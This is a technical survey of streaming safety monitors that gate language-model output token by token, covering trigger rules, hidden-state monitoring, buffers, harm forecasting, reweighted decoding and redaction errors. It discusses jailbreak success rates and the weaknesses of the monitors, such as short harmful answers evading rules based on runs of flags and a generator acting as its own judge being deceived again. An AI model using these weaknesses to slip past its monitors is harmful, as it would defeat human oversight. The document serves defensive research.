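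The next table shows the token at which each of several rules stops the response, for four invented series of scores. The last series is for a one-word answer, such as "Yes" to "Can I double the dose?" The threshold is 0.5 except for HaloGuard, and the moving average starts at zero.

| Trigger rule | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.98 |
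|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Two flags anywhere | never | 5 | 4 | never |
| Two flags in a row | never | never | 4 | never |
| Moving average | never | never | 5 | never |
| HaloGuard: one at 0.975 or two in a row at 0.70 | never | never | 5 | 1 |

Three of the five rules can't stop the one-word answer, however high its score. Lenin and colleagues therefore considered only rules that can fire on harmful responses of one to three tokens. They point out that rules based on long runs or window averages get a good average F1 on benchmarks despite this weakness, because most harmful test responses are long. Similarly, the Streaming Content Monitor at $k = 4$ can't stop a harmful answer shorter than four tokens.

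A threshold could also vary with position. To keep the total rate of false stops within $\alpha$ however long the response gets, a developer could set the threshold at token $t$ so that the false positive rate there is at most $\alpha/(t(t+1))$. These rates sum to at most $\alpha$, and the guarantee holds even if errors are correlated. But with $\alpha$ at 1%, the permitted rate at token 400 is about one in 16 million, so the gate would miss almost all harm that late in a response.

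Short prefixes are ambiguous, which argues for the opposite schedule, where the gate needs stronger evidence to stop the response early on than it does later. Kelp's training has a similar effect because it pushes early scores towards harmless. HaloGuard, the Streaming Content Monitor and TrajGuard keep their thresholds fixed. A schedule would have to be tested on responses in which harm begins at many different points, or it would just be fitted to where harm tends to occur in the benchmark.

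### Following the path of the hidden states

TrajGuard (Liu et al., Findings of ACL 2026) checks for a sustained drift in the generator's hidden states. The idea is that a jailbreak prompt can look harmless, but the states move towards a harmful region once the generator starts writing the answer. In the paper's plots, this shift takes more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B and happens almost immediately on Vicuna-7B.

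To define the regions, Liu and colleagues recorded hidden states for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions at the eight layers that best separated them. For each layer and class, they computed the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the states spread around the mean. The distance of a state $z$ from a class is

$d(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu)$

so a deviation counts for less in directions where the class varies a lot. The risk at a token is its distance from the benign class minus its distance from the malicious class. TrajGuard then works as follows:

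1. At each layer, average the risk over the latest eight tokens, leaving out extreme values.
2. Average the results over the eight layers and add them to a moving average.
3. If the moving average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause the generator.
4. Ask a language model whether the prompt and the text so far are safe.
5. If the verdict is "unsafe", end the response. If it is "safe", reset the risk score and continue.

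The three consecutive readings provide less evidence than three independent readings would, because their eight-token windows cover only ten different tokens and share six of them. The moving average makes the readings even more similar. The language model in step 4 provides a more independent check, although in the main tests it was the generator itself with a different prompt.

The table shows the average success rate of 12 jailbreak attacks, each based on 100 harmful behaviours. The middle column is for a version of Qwen3Guard that checked only the prompt.

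| Generator | No defence | Qwen3Guard on prompts | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard's reported 95% defence rate includes attacks that would have failed anyway. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 65% without a defence to about 5%, a relative reduction of 92%. Most stops came after 18 to 33 tokens, but DeepInception attacks, which hide a request in nested fictional scenes, took about 86 tokens to stop.

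TrajGuard's advertised false positive rate of under 1.5% is the amount it adds to the model's existing rate on 250 safe but sensitive questions from XSTest. Without TrajGuard, Vicuna-7B already had a false positive rate of 37% on these questions, presumably because of its own refusals. On 200 ordinary instructions, TrajGuard added no false positives.

Most of this precision comes from the judge. Without it, TrajGuard raised the false positive rate on the harmless questions by 18.4 points instead of 1.0. Running the judge every 40 tokens without monitoring the hidden states also raised the rate by 1.0 point, but it added 750 milliseconds per response, compared with 190 for the full system. So monitoring the hidden states mainly saves time by showing when to call the judge. Liu and colleagues don't report attack success for either reduced version, so it's unclear whether this monitoring also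 catches attacks that periodic checks would miss.

If the generator also acts as the judge, a prompt that deceives it once may deceive it again. Replacing it as the judge with a specially trained Qwen3Guard cut the DeepInception attack's success rate on Mistral from 19% to 6%. However, Qwen3Guard had trained on other examples of the same attack, so the gain could be smaller on an unfamiliar one.

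### Buying time with a display buffer

A display buffer holds back the latest $b$ tokens so the gate can judge them before the reader sees them. If the gate reacts $d$ tokens after harm begins, the reader sees up to $d - b$ harmful tokens, or none if $b$ is at least $d$. The text starts $b$ tokens late but then appears at its normal speed. At the generator's speed in the Kelp test, a 5-token buffer delays the text by 0.11 seconds and a 40-token buffer by 0.88 seconds.

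Even a very short buffer can be useful. The median alarm from ToRA, the gate that adapts a generator's upper layers, came five tokens after the harm began. A five-token buffer would hide all the harmful text in about half of the responses the gate catches. Responses with later alarms would need a longer buffer, and no buffer helps with harm that the gate never flags.

Buffers also help with matches that the next few characters could undo. Frost gives the example of a pattern for the whole word "cat", which matches a text ending in "cat" but no longer matches once the text continues to "cats". If the system acts on the first match, it can't take the decision back. Waiting for the next character avoids this problem and adds almost no delay.

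*SentGuard* uses a longer buffer and shows only sentences it has already checked. This delays the text by roughly a sentence, which averages about 20 words in FineHarm's harmful responses. Across five benchmarks, *SentGuard* reports detecting 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, with false positives on 7.41% of safe ones. A whole sentence gives the guard much more context than a single token, but wrongly stopping about one in 13 safe responses would still be far too many for a chat service.

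*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a 40-token buffer so that it can replace unsafe text before anyone sees it. A guard checks the response every 20 tokens. If it finds something unsafe, the system clears the buffer, rewinds the generator by 40 tokens and writes that part again, up to five times. Harmful text that starts just after one check may not be checked for another 20 tokens, so the guard must detect it within about 20 more tokens for the rewind to remove all of it.

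### Can a gate predict harm?

An accurate forecast would reduce exposure without making the reader wait. *AERIC*, the monitor for dialogue that is harmful only by implication, tries to recognise harm up to 16 tokens before it begins. It reads one layer of the generator's hidden states and combines three small linear heads:

- The hazard head, $f_t$, estimates whether harm is about to begin. Its training labels come from FineHarm and equal 1 at the first harmful token and the 16 tokens before it.
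- The support head, $c_t$, recognises safe and supportive language, so that an emotional conversation doesn't set off an alarm merely because it is intense.
- The residual head, $r_t$, measures how far the response has moved from the prompt in an unsafe direction. It learns this from safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts.

The score is $g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, and the monitor applies the moving average described above. The heads have 387 trainable parameters in total. In a latency test with Qwen3-8B, the monitor added 2.3% to generation time, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream added 79.4%.

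The main results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Test set | Responses | AERIC on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiaSafety | 1,094 | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) |
| Harmful Advice | 550 | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |

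AERIC is ahead on both sets, although the intervals overlap. This is impressive for such a small monitor, but it doesn't show that AERIC can predict harm before it appears, because the test uses the score at the end of a complete response. The moving average gives about 97% of its weight to the last ten tokens, and by then any harm has usually appeared. The hazard head alone reached only 0.687 on Harmful Advice. Adding the support head raised this to 0.843, so most of the improvement came from recognising safe language.

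A second test measured how often AERIC fired early in answers to harmful requests. Its threshold allowed false alarms on at most 10% of safe calibration responses. With Qwen3-8B, AERIC fired within 64 tokens on 64.4% of 320 HarmBench requests, and the Qwen guard fired on 10.6%. However, AERIC's false-alarm allowance was generous, while the guard kept its usual decision rule. Every alarm also counted as a success, even if the generator's answer was harmless.

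Nearly nine in ten of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens. The monitor may have predicted that the answers would become harmful, or it may have based its alarms mostly on the prompts, as HaloGuard did after its first phase of training. Comparing its alarms on safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts would distinguish these explanations, but this test contains only harmful prompts.

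### Text that might have ended harmlessly

The main objection to forecasting is that it stops a response because of text the generator hasn't written and might never write. Lenin and colleagues give the example of the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

*Predict, Don't React* partly addresses this by training its guard, StreamGuard (unrelated to StreamGuardBench), to predict the average harmfulness of possible continuations. For each training prefix, four language models write four continuations each, and a judge scores all 16. An opening that usually leads to harmless continuations therefore gets a low target score, even if the original response turned out to be harmful.

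The paper also reports tests of other ways to combine the 16 scores. The table shows results for guards with 8 billion parameters. "On time" means the guard stopped the response before the end of its first unsafe sentence, measured on 813 harmful responses. The last column is the false positive rate on harmless XSTest responses.

| Guard | On time | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, average continuation | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
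| StreamGuard, most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

Judging a prefix by its worst continuation is what the objection warns against, and it raises false positives by about half. When StreamGuard uses the average over continuations instead, it stops more harmful responses on time than the Qwen guard, with about the same false positive rate. In 91% of the harmful responses, the unsafe sentence is the first one, and a stop anywhere in that sentence counts as on time, even if it comes after the harm.

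Perfect forecasts would also keep errors from accumulating. Suppose a gate used the true probability of a harmful ending at every check and stopped the response once it reached 90%. At least 90% of the stopped responses would then have ended harmfully, regardless of their length or how often the gate checked. If 1% of all responses were harmful, at most about 0.11% would be wrongly stopped. A learned gate's estimates differ from the true probability, so each of the hundreds of checks is again a chance for an error to push the estimate over the threshold.

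Even if a gate forecasts the probability of harm perfectly, its designers must choose how many harmless responses to sacrifice. If $C_h$ measures how bad it is to let harm through and $C_f$ how bad it is to stop a harmless response, the gate should stop a response when the probability of harm exceeds $C_f/(C_f + C_h)$. For a harm nine times as bad as a wrong stop, that threshold is 10%, and up to nine in ten of the stopped responses could have ended harmlessly. The objection that gates stop harmless responses therefore carries little weight for instructions that could kill many people, but a lot for ordinary medical questions.

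### After the stop

The loss from a wrong stop, $C_f$, depends on what the system does next. The simplest choice, a fixed refusal message, is fast and can't introduce new harm, but the user doesn't get the rest of the answer and may see half a sentence above the message. *AERIC* leaves the choice of response open and warns that automatic stops can produce confusing truncations. As alternatives, it suggests asking the user a clarifying question or passing the case to a person.

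Regeneration gives the user a complete answer even after a false alarm. In *CARE*, the generator first writes a short criticism of its own text, beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and continues from there. Hu and colleagues report that this left 4.5% of responses on BeaverTails harmful, compared with 12.3% for the unmodified generator in their pilot study. The wait averaged 57 tokens, including an initial buffer of 40.

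Hu and colleagues describe the correction as invisible to the user, but the criticism fills the new buffer and so becomes part of the answer. After a false alarm, a user who asked an innocent question would read an apology for harmful text that the generator never wrote. A system could avoid this by using the criticism as a hidden instruction. It also needs a fallback, such as a refusal message, for when all five attempts fail.

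When a guard rejects a claim, *C-SafeGen* (2026) returns to an earlier point and regenerates the text one claim at a time. According to its theorem, the basic version produces the same distribution of answers as the original generator restricted to answers the guard accepts. The theorem assumes that a risky beginning always makes the whole answer risky. This assumption fails for "Some people double the dose. This is dangerous", where the second sentence makes the first one safe. Even when the assumption holds, harmful claims can still appear if the guard accepts them.

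A second model can instead review the alarm before the system ends the response, as TrajGuard's judge does. If the judge overrules the alarm, the generator continues and the user notices only a pause, so the first gate can use a lower threshold and catch more harm. TrajGuard called its judge 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and 0.47 times per sensitive XSTest question, so people asking sensitive but harmless questions would experience most of the pauses.

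## Can a gate change the next token instead of removing it?

Reweighting acts before the generator picks a token, so it leaves no marker or broken-off sentence in the text. The difficulty is that the gate has to judge tokens the generator might choose, including the text each is likely to lead to.

### The value of a prefix

The value of a prefix is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the generator writes the rest without intervention. It equals one minus the forecast label described earlier. Suppose the generator has written "If the pain returns early," and gives "double" a probability of 0.7 and "ask" 0.3. After "double", the response ends safely 20% of the time (with "double-check the label", for example), so the value is 0.2. After "ask", the value is 0.9. Before the generator chooses, the value is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.41.

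Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, worked out how to make every response meet a condition while changing the generator as little as possible. The ideal is to rule out the unsafe responses and leave the relative probabilities of the safe ones as they were. A service could do this without a gate by having the generator write whole responses until one was safe, but then it couldn't show an answer until it was complete. To get the same result one token at a time, the system uses

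$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\dfrac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}$

where $p$ is the generator's probability, $q$ is the new one, and $V_{t-1}$ and $V_t$ are the values before and after the token. This is Bayes' rule. A token's probability, given that the response ends safely, is its original probability times the chance of a safe ending after it, divided by the chance before it.

| Token | Original probability | Value after it | Product | New probability (product ÷ 0.41) |
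|---|---|---|---|---|
| double | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| ask | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Over a 400-token response, the factors $\frac{V_1}{V_0} \cdot \frac{V_2}{V_1} \cdots \frac{V_{400}}{V_{399}}$ multiply to $V_{400}/V_0$ because the intermediate values cancel. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so every safe response becomes $1/V_0$ times as likely and every unsafe one becomes impossible.

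"Double" still has a probability of 0.34, even though 80% of its continuations are harmful, because 34% of all safe responses begin with "double" and the rule preserves that share. The gate blocks harmful continuations at later steps. Once the text reads "double the", for instance, a token that makes the response certain to be harmful has a value of 0 and can't be drawn. If the gate acted only once, the chance of a safe response would rise from 41% to just 66%.

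### Soft rules and hard gates

A hard gate blocks every token whose value is below a threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block "double" and leave "ask" as the only choice. Several other methods multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and then rescale. The table shows the effect of a single intervention.

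| Rule | "double" | "ask" | Safe if the generator then continues alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Value after ÷ value before | 0.34 | 0.66 | 66% |
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 64% |
| Exponential, λ = 10 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 90% |
| Hard gate at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) is an early example of the exponential rule. A reward model scores the most likely next tokens, and the system adds a multiple of each score to the token's logit, which multiplies its probability by an exponential factor. DetoxiGen (2024) adjusts token probabilities without estimating values. It compares the generator with a version trained to write toxic text and lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely under the toxic version.

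The exponential rule never blocks a token completely, because it can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most $e^\lambda$. Suppose "dose" has a probability of 0.95 after "double the" and a value of 0, and every alternative has a value of 1. With $\lambda = 2$, the system would still draw "dose" 72% of the time.

The hard gate rejects harmless text that starts with the same word as harmful text. Blocking "double" to prevent "double the dose" would also rule out "double-check the label", losing the 34% of safe responses that begin with "double". But the hard gate leaves the probabilities unchanged when every token the generator might draw is above the threshold, while the other rules adjust them slightly even when all the options are almost certainly fine.

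Errors in the gate's value estimates also affect the rules differently. If the gate estimates the value of "ask" at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the hard gate's decision stays the same, while the exact rule's probability for "double" rises from 0.34 to 0.37. But if the true value of "double" is 0.48 and the gate estimates 0.52, the hard gate lets it through at its full probability of 0.7.

### Learning the values

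Nobody can compute the true values, because that would require checking every possible ending, so Meng and colleagues had the generator write responses, labelled each by whether it met the condition, and trained a second model to predict that label at every position. The method therefore needs no token labels, and its targets are the same as in the simplest version of Anthropic's per-token training. The second model outputs values for every token in the vocabulary at once, and a generation step takes at most twice as long as without it.

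A further loss term encourages consistency, meaning that the value before a token should equal the weighted average of the values after it. This prevents errors from building up over a long response. The paper's analysis implies that if the estimates are perfectly consistent and within a factor of 1.1 of the true values, at least 1/1.1² (about 83%) of responses will be safe, whatever their length. Without consistency, the guarantee weakens with every token.

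Meng and colleagues tested their method on keyword coverage and formality, not safety. When GPT-2 Large had to write sentences containing given keywords, the method raised coverage of the keywords from 87.0% to 97.1%. When the task was to make translations more formal, it raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.51 for FUDGE, an earlier method, and the translations also matched the references better than FUDGE's did. The researchers suspect that FUDGE did worse because its classifier was trained on text that the generator hadn't written. They also found that their own model tended to correct informal words such as "gonna", which may raise the formality score without improving much else. A safety gate could likewise learn to avoid whatever words its labelling classifier penalizes.

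### Why intervene only sometimes?

Changing the generator's behaviour at every token can make the text less fluent. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text lower probability. *GAPS* (2026) tested methods that steer a generator by altering its hidden states, which changes the next-token probabilities indirectly. DSAS and CAST, which turn steering on or off at each token, gave lower perplexity than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (2024) uses a separate validator to check the leading candidate continuations, but only at selected steps.

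Selective intervention doesn't always work better, though. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduces UDDIA, a method that adjusts a few of the generator's weights while it writes. To reduce social bias, UDDIA intervenes only at tokens where the predictions differ too much between demographic groups. The researchers found a similar gate less effective for toxicity, so there they adjusted the weights at every token instead.

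This may be because a toxic phrase usually spans several tokens. By the time the classifier intervenes, the sentence may already be leading to an insult, and changing one word may not be enough to prevent it. The classifier will also miss some tokens it should have changed.

If UDDIA's finished text has too high a perplexity, the system generates it again from the beginning, adjusting fewer of the generator's layers each time. It stops when the text is fluent enough or it runs out of layers, in which case it keeps the most fluent attempt. Toxicity doesn't trigger regeneration, so this is not a second safety check. Regeneration also can't work with a streamed answer, because the reader would already have seen the first attempt.

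*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), another study of steering, has mixed results. On GPT-2, steering at selected tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.05 to 0.12 less than steering whole selected inputs. On a Gemma model, token-level steering did better than input-level steering at layer 20 but worse at layer 10. Gating therefore preserves fluency fairly reliably, but it can also make steering less effective at reducing harm.

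### Filtering candidates by value

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, combine learned values with a hard gate. At each step, the system does the following:

1. Draw one token from the generator's ordinary distribution.
2. Estimate the value of the text with this token added. If it is at least $c$, keep the token.
3. Otherwise, draw 39 more candidates and keep the first whose value is at least $c$.
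4. If every candidate fails, keep the one with the highest value.

The value estimator is a three-layer network that takes the generator's hidden state for the candidate token as input. The generator has to compute this state for every accepted token anyway, so most of the extra computation comes from rejected candidates.

If the values were exact, this gate would make every finished response safe as long as the prompt's value was at least $c$. The value before a token is the average of the values after each possible next token, so at least one token would always pass. The finished response would also have to pass, and because its value can only be 0 or 1, it would have to be safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove only the weaker result that the chance of a safe ending never falls below $c$. In practice, remaining harm therefore comes from errors in the estimates, from prompts that start with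 a low value, and from candidates that the system keeps because it found nothing better.

### Limiting unnecessary interventions

The paper's main theoretical result concerns false positives. A false intervention occurs when the gate rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely. If a prompt leads to a safe response with probability $p$, and the values are exact, the share of safe responses that the gate disturbs is at most

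$\dfrac{c}{1-c} \cdot \dfrac{1-p}{p}$

To see why, consider the odds of harm, $(1-V_t)/V_t$. If $p$ is 0.9, they start at 1 to 9. The value falls below a threshold of 0.5 only if the odds rise above 1 to 1, a ninefold increase. Among responses that end safely, the odds on average neither rise nor fall from one token to the next. Because they also can't be negative, they have at most a one in nine chance of ever growing ninefold. The gate therefore disturbs at most 11% of safe responses to this prompt, however long they are. For a prompt with $p = 0.99$, the limit is 1%. For one with $p = 0.41$, the same calculation gives 144%, so it sets no useful limit.

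Estimated values don't satisfy this bound, so Einbinder and colleagues choose $c$ from data. They take safe responses that the generator wrote to new prompts and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then set $c$ as high as possible while keeping the share of these minimums below $c$ within a chosen limit, $\alpha$. With 860 safe responses and $\alpha = 5\%$, at most 42 minimums may fall below $c$. This keeps the expected rate of false interventions within $\alpha$ even if the estimates are poor, because poor estimates lead to a lower $c$ and a weaker gate.

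The guarantee assumes that future safe responses resemble the calibration data. It also applies only to the average over all prompts, so the rate could be much higher for sensitive but harmless questions. It does not cover how many harmful responses the gate prevents.

### What the filter achieves

Einbinder and colleagues tested three generators with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on three safety datasets. The table shows their results on one of the datasets, HH-RLHF, where 84% of responses were harmless without a gate.

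| Limit on false interventions, α | Harmless | Judged helpful | Identical to the original | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At the 5% limit, the gate did not measurably improve safety. The same was true on BeaverTails, where 86.0% of responses were harmless without the gate and 86.5% with it. Raising the limit to 45% cut the share of harmful responses on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5%, but let the gate disturb nearly half of the safe ones. A service that wants to leave ordinary answers alone would therefore get little protection from this gate.

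The main problem seems to be the replacement tokens rather than poor detection. At the 5% limit, about 17% of responses changed. False interventions can account for only about 4 percentage points of that, which leaves 13 points for responses that would have been harmful. Roughly four in five harmful responses must therefore have changed, yet the total share of harmful responses stayed about the same. Apparently the generator usually still produced a harmful answer after the change. A low limit on false interventions requires a low $c$, so a rejected token can be replaced by one that is only slightly safer. A gate that stopped the response at the same point would have prevented any harm after it.

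The paper's examples show both outcomes. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the generator originally gave advice on theft, while the filtered version gave advice on appraising jewellery, which is safe but answers a different question. Asked how to manipulate people emotionally, the generator originally explained why manipulation is harmful. The gate rejected a token in this safe answer, and the new version described manipulation tactics. A false positive in a redacting gate only hides harmless text, but this false positive led the generator to write something harmful.

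The fall in helpfulness is less worrying than it looks, because the judge is told to rate compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a safe alternative as unhelpful. A gate that works as intended should therefore lower this score.

The safety scores are less certain than they appear in the table, because the same Llama model labelled the training responses and judged the results. The gate may have learned some of that model's mistakes, and the test wouldn't reveal them. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 examples, or 91.4%, after adjusting its instructions to improve agreement. They disagreed on the other 8.6%, which is larger than the 6.5% of responses that the judge still labelled harmful at the 45% limit.

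The filter kept responses much closer to the originals than three other methods that used the same value estimates, with a similar balance of safety and helpfulness. The other methods changed every response. Staying close to the originals is an advantage if they have qualities that the safety score ignores, such as style.

The evidence that the hard gate tolerates errors better is weaker. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the values and compared their filter with controlled decoding, which uses the exponential rule. The filter scored higher on harmlessness in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it was already ahead without noise. At the highest noise level, the filter's score had fallen by an average of 2.7 points across the three datasets, and controlled decoding's had fallen by 1.0. Controlled decoding was also run with $\lambda = 0.2$, a weak setting that can change the odds between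 two tokens by at most 22%, which limits the damage noise can do.

### Inserting a hidden instruction

A gate can also change the text that the generator continues from. SafeNudge, presented in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025), does this with a small classifier that reads the generator's last-layer hidden state for the newest token. When the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the system replaces that token with a hidden message that begins "Sorry, I was going to generate an unsafe response" and tells the generator to make the rest safe. The system then repeats the last few visible words after the message so that the generator continues the sentence smoothly, and it shows the reader only the continuation.

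In one example, the generator was describing a website promoting conspiracy theories and had reached the words "for the purpose of" when SafeNudge inserted its hidden message. The generator continued with "education and exposure" and described a site that debunks the theories. *CARE*, which also has the generator criticise its own text, leaves the criticism in the answer. SafeNudge keeps its message out of the answer, but it doesn't rewind, so any harmful words before the message stay on the screen.

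Fonseca and colleagues simulated successful jailbreaks by making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin its answers to 260 harmful requests with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". They also gave the model 260 ordinary tasks from IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. For comparison, they built a hard gate that used the same classifier to block unsafe candidates at every token.

| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Perplexity, harmful requests | Perplexity, ordinary tasks | IFEval score | Relative time per token, harmful requests |
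|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 55.4% | 5.4 | 10.5 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Hard gate | 45.4% | 20.2 | 11.1 | 0.56 | 3.1 |
| SafeNudge | 25.0% | 6.6 | 14.5 | 0.55 | 1.3 |

SafeNudge reduced the share of unsafe answers by 30.4 percentage points, slightly more than half. The hard gate achieved a third of that reduction and made the text much less fluent. This may be partly because the forced opening left few good options. If the classifier rejects every likely next token, the hard gate picks the one with the lowest risk score, however badly it fits the sentence. A hidden message can change the direction of the whole answer, while the hard gate can only choose among tokens to which the generator already assigns high probability.

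SafeNudge degrades harmless answers more than the paper's summary implies. On ordinary tasks, perplexity rose from 10.5 to 14.5, or 38%, and the IFEval score fell by a tenth. Fonseca and colleagues call the effect on fluency negligible, citing a smaller rise in perplexity from 5.4 to 6.6, or 22%. SafeNudge changes text only when its classifier raises an alarm, so false alarms probably caused most of the loss on ordinary tasks. The classifier was trained on only 3,900 responses, with ordinary examples drawn from the same IFEval collection as the test, so it might raise more false alarms on other kinds of request.

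SafeNudge also depends on the generator's tendency to follow the hidden message. On an uncensored version of the same Llama model, unsafe answers fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%, about the same as with the hard gate. SafeNudge sends at most one message per response because further ones slowed generation, so it doesn't intervene again if the generator fails to follow the message or later returns to the harmful request.

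## What do gate errors do to the text a reader receives?

The damage from a gate's error depends on what the gate does and which word it affects. Suppose a gate wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless tokens, with independent errors, and the model writes a harmless answer of 500 tokens. If the gate redacts each flagged token, it hides half a token on average. If it stops the answer at the first flag, it removes about 107 tokens on average, or 21% of the answer. Redaction removes far less text, but hiding even one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

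| Action | The gate flags harmless text | The gate misses harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Redact | A gap hides a fact or reverses it | The harmful word stays visible, and may let the reader guess what nearby markers cover |
| Replace | The answer makes a different claim, usually with no sign of the change | The harmful text stays, perhaps beside a substitute that contradicts it |
| Stop | Everything that follows disappears, including corrections and warnings | The harmful passage continues until a later flag, if there is one |
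| Reweight | The generator writes a different sentence, which may be worse | The harmful token stays as likely as before |

Wrong replacements are the hardest errors for a reader to notice. A marker shows that text is missing, and a sentence that breaks off suggests it. But if the gate replaces "take it with food" with "ask a pharmacist", the sentence reads normally, and the reader has no reason to look for the lost instruction.

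### A missing "not"

A gate could wrongly flag "not" in the warning "Do not combine these medicines" because it learned from sentences such as "Do not call an ambulance", where "not" is the word to remove. Without a display buffer, the gate has to decide whether to flag "not" before the generator writes "combine" or "call", and the prompt may not contain enough information to decide correctly.

Suppose a gate wrongly flags "not" in "Do not combine these medicines." If the interface marks the removed token, the reader sees "Do [REDACTED] combine these medicines." Most people would probably guess "not", but "always" fits too. If the interface deletes the token without a marker, or a screen reader skips the marker, the warning becomes "Do combine these medicines." If the gate also flags "Do", the remaining text is "combine these medicines", which reads as an instruction.

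A gate can reverse the meaning of a sentence by removing words such as "never", "unless" or "less than". Stopping the response early can also reverse the meaning when a condition comes last. If a gate ends the response at "but" in "You can combine these medicines, but only if your doctor agrees", the reader gets the permission without the condition.

A redacting gate could reduce this risk by hiding the whole clause whenever it flags a negation. Losing the warning is bad for the reader, but less bad than receiving the opposite instruction. Exempting "not" from redaction wouldn't work, because the advice against calling an ambulance would stay on the screen.

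### A missing name

Redaction can also fail when the gate hides a person's name but keeps details that identify her. Suppose the generator writes that a named woman, "the pharmacist who won the lottery last spring", is being treated for depression, and the gate hides only her name. Even in a region with 200 pharmacists, probably only one won the lottery last spring, so a reader could identify her. A gate that looks for sensitive words will keep the whole description because no word in it is sensitive by itself. If the annotators marked only names, the gate will still get a perfect score.

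Replacement works better than redaction here because "a patient" can stand in for both the name and the description. But the gate would have to detect that the details together identify someone, which is the same difficulty as with the two paracetamol sentences.

The party game Taboo provides some indirect evidence of how much readers can recover. One player describes a word without using a list of closely related words, and the others guess it. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026), eight people played the game with Italian cards. Other players guessed the word from 85% of the carefully written descriptions and 95% of the spontaneous ones. The describers were trying to be understood, so one would expect lower figures for text that a gate has redacted, although a generator's answers to questions are also meant to be understood.

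They also had two language models write descriptions. People guessed 38.1% of the target words when the system blocked the forbidden words during generation, compared with 23.4% when a prompt told the model to avoid them. The researchers suggest that blocking pushes a model towards precise paraphrases, while instructions make it vague. The percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so chance could explain much of the difference. The blocked models also sometimes used the target word itself, which wasn't one of the forbidden words, and this may have helped the guessers. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that blocking words hides an idea better than asking a model to avoid them.

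### What the generator does next

A gate's error can spread to later text, and how it spreads depends on which version the generator continues from.

If the generator reads its own original text, as in HiddenGuard, the gate has to catch every later repetition of the harmful content. If the gate has a 90% chance of hiding each mention and its errors are independent, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one of three mentions stays visible. In practice, a gate that recognised the first mention would probably recognise a near copy, so the risk comes mainly from rewordings. A wrong redaction does little further damage in this design. After the reader sees "Do [REDACTED] combine these medicines", the generator may continue with "Together they can damage the liver", which makes it obvious that the missing word is "not".

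If the generator continues from the edited text, the advantages are reversed. A correct edit can turn the rest of the answer away from harm. But if the gate wrongly deletes "not", the generator continues from "Do combine these medicines", and the natural next sentence explains how to take them together. One false positive then produces new harmful advice, much as a wrongly rejected token did in the manipulation example from value-filtered decoding. So a gate with many false positives should probably leave the generator's context unchanged, while an accurate gate can edit it.

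Editing the context doesn't guarantee a change of subject, either. In *Nevermind*, Kim (2024) blocked a list of words by setting their probabilities to zero, but the model substituted similar words or misspellings. When Kim instead replaced a blocked word with the phrase "... nevermind, let", the model changed direction more often, but traces of the original idea stayed in the text. The evidence is a single illustrated conversation, so it shows that substitution happens but not how often.

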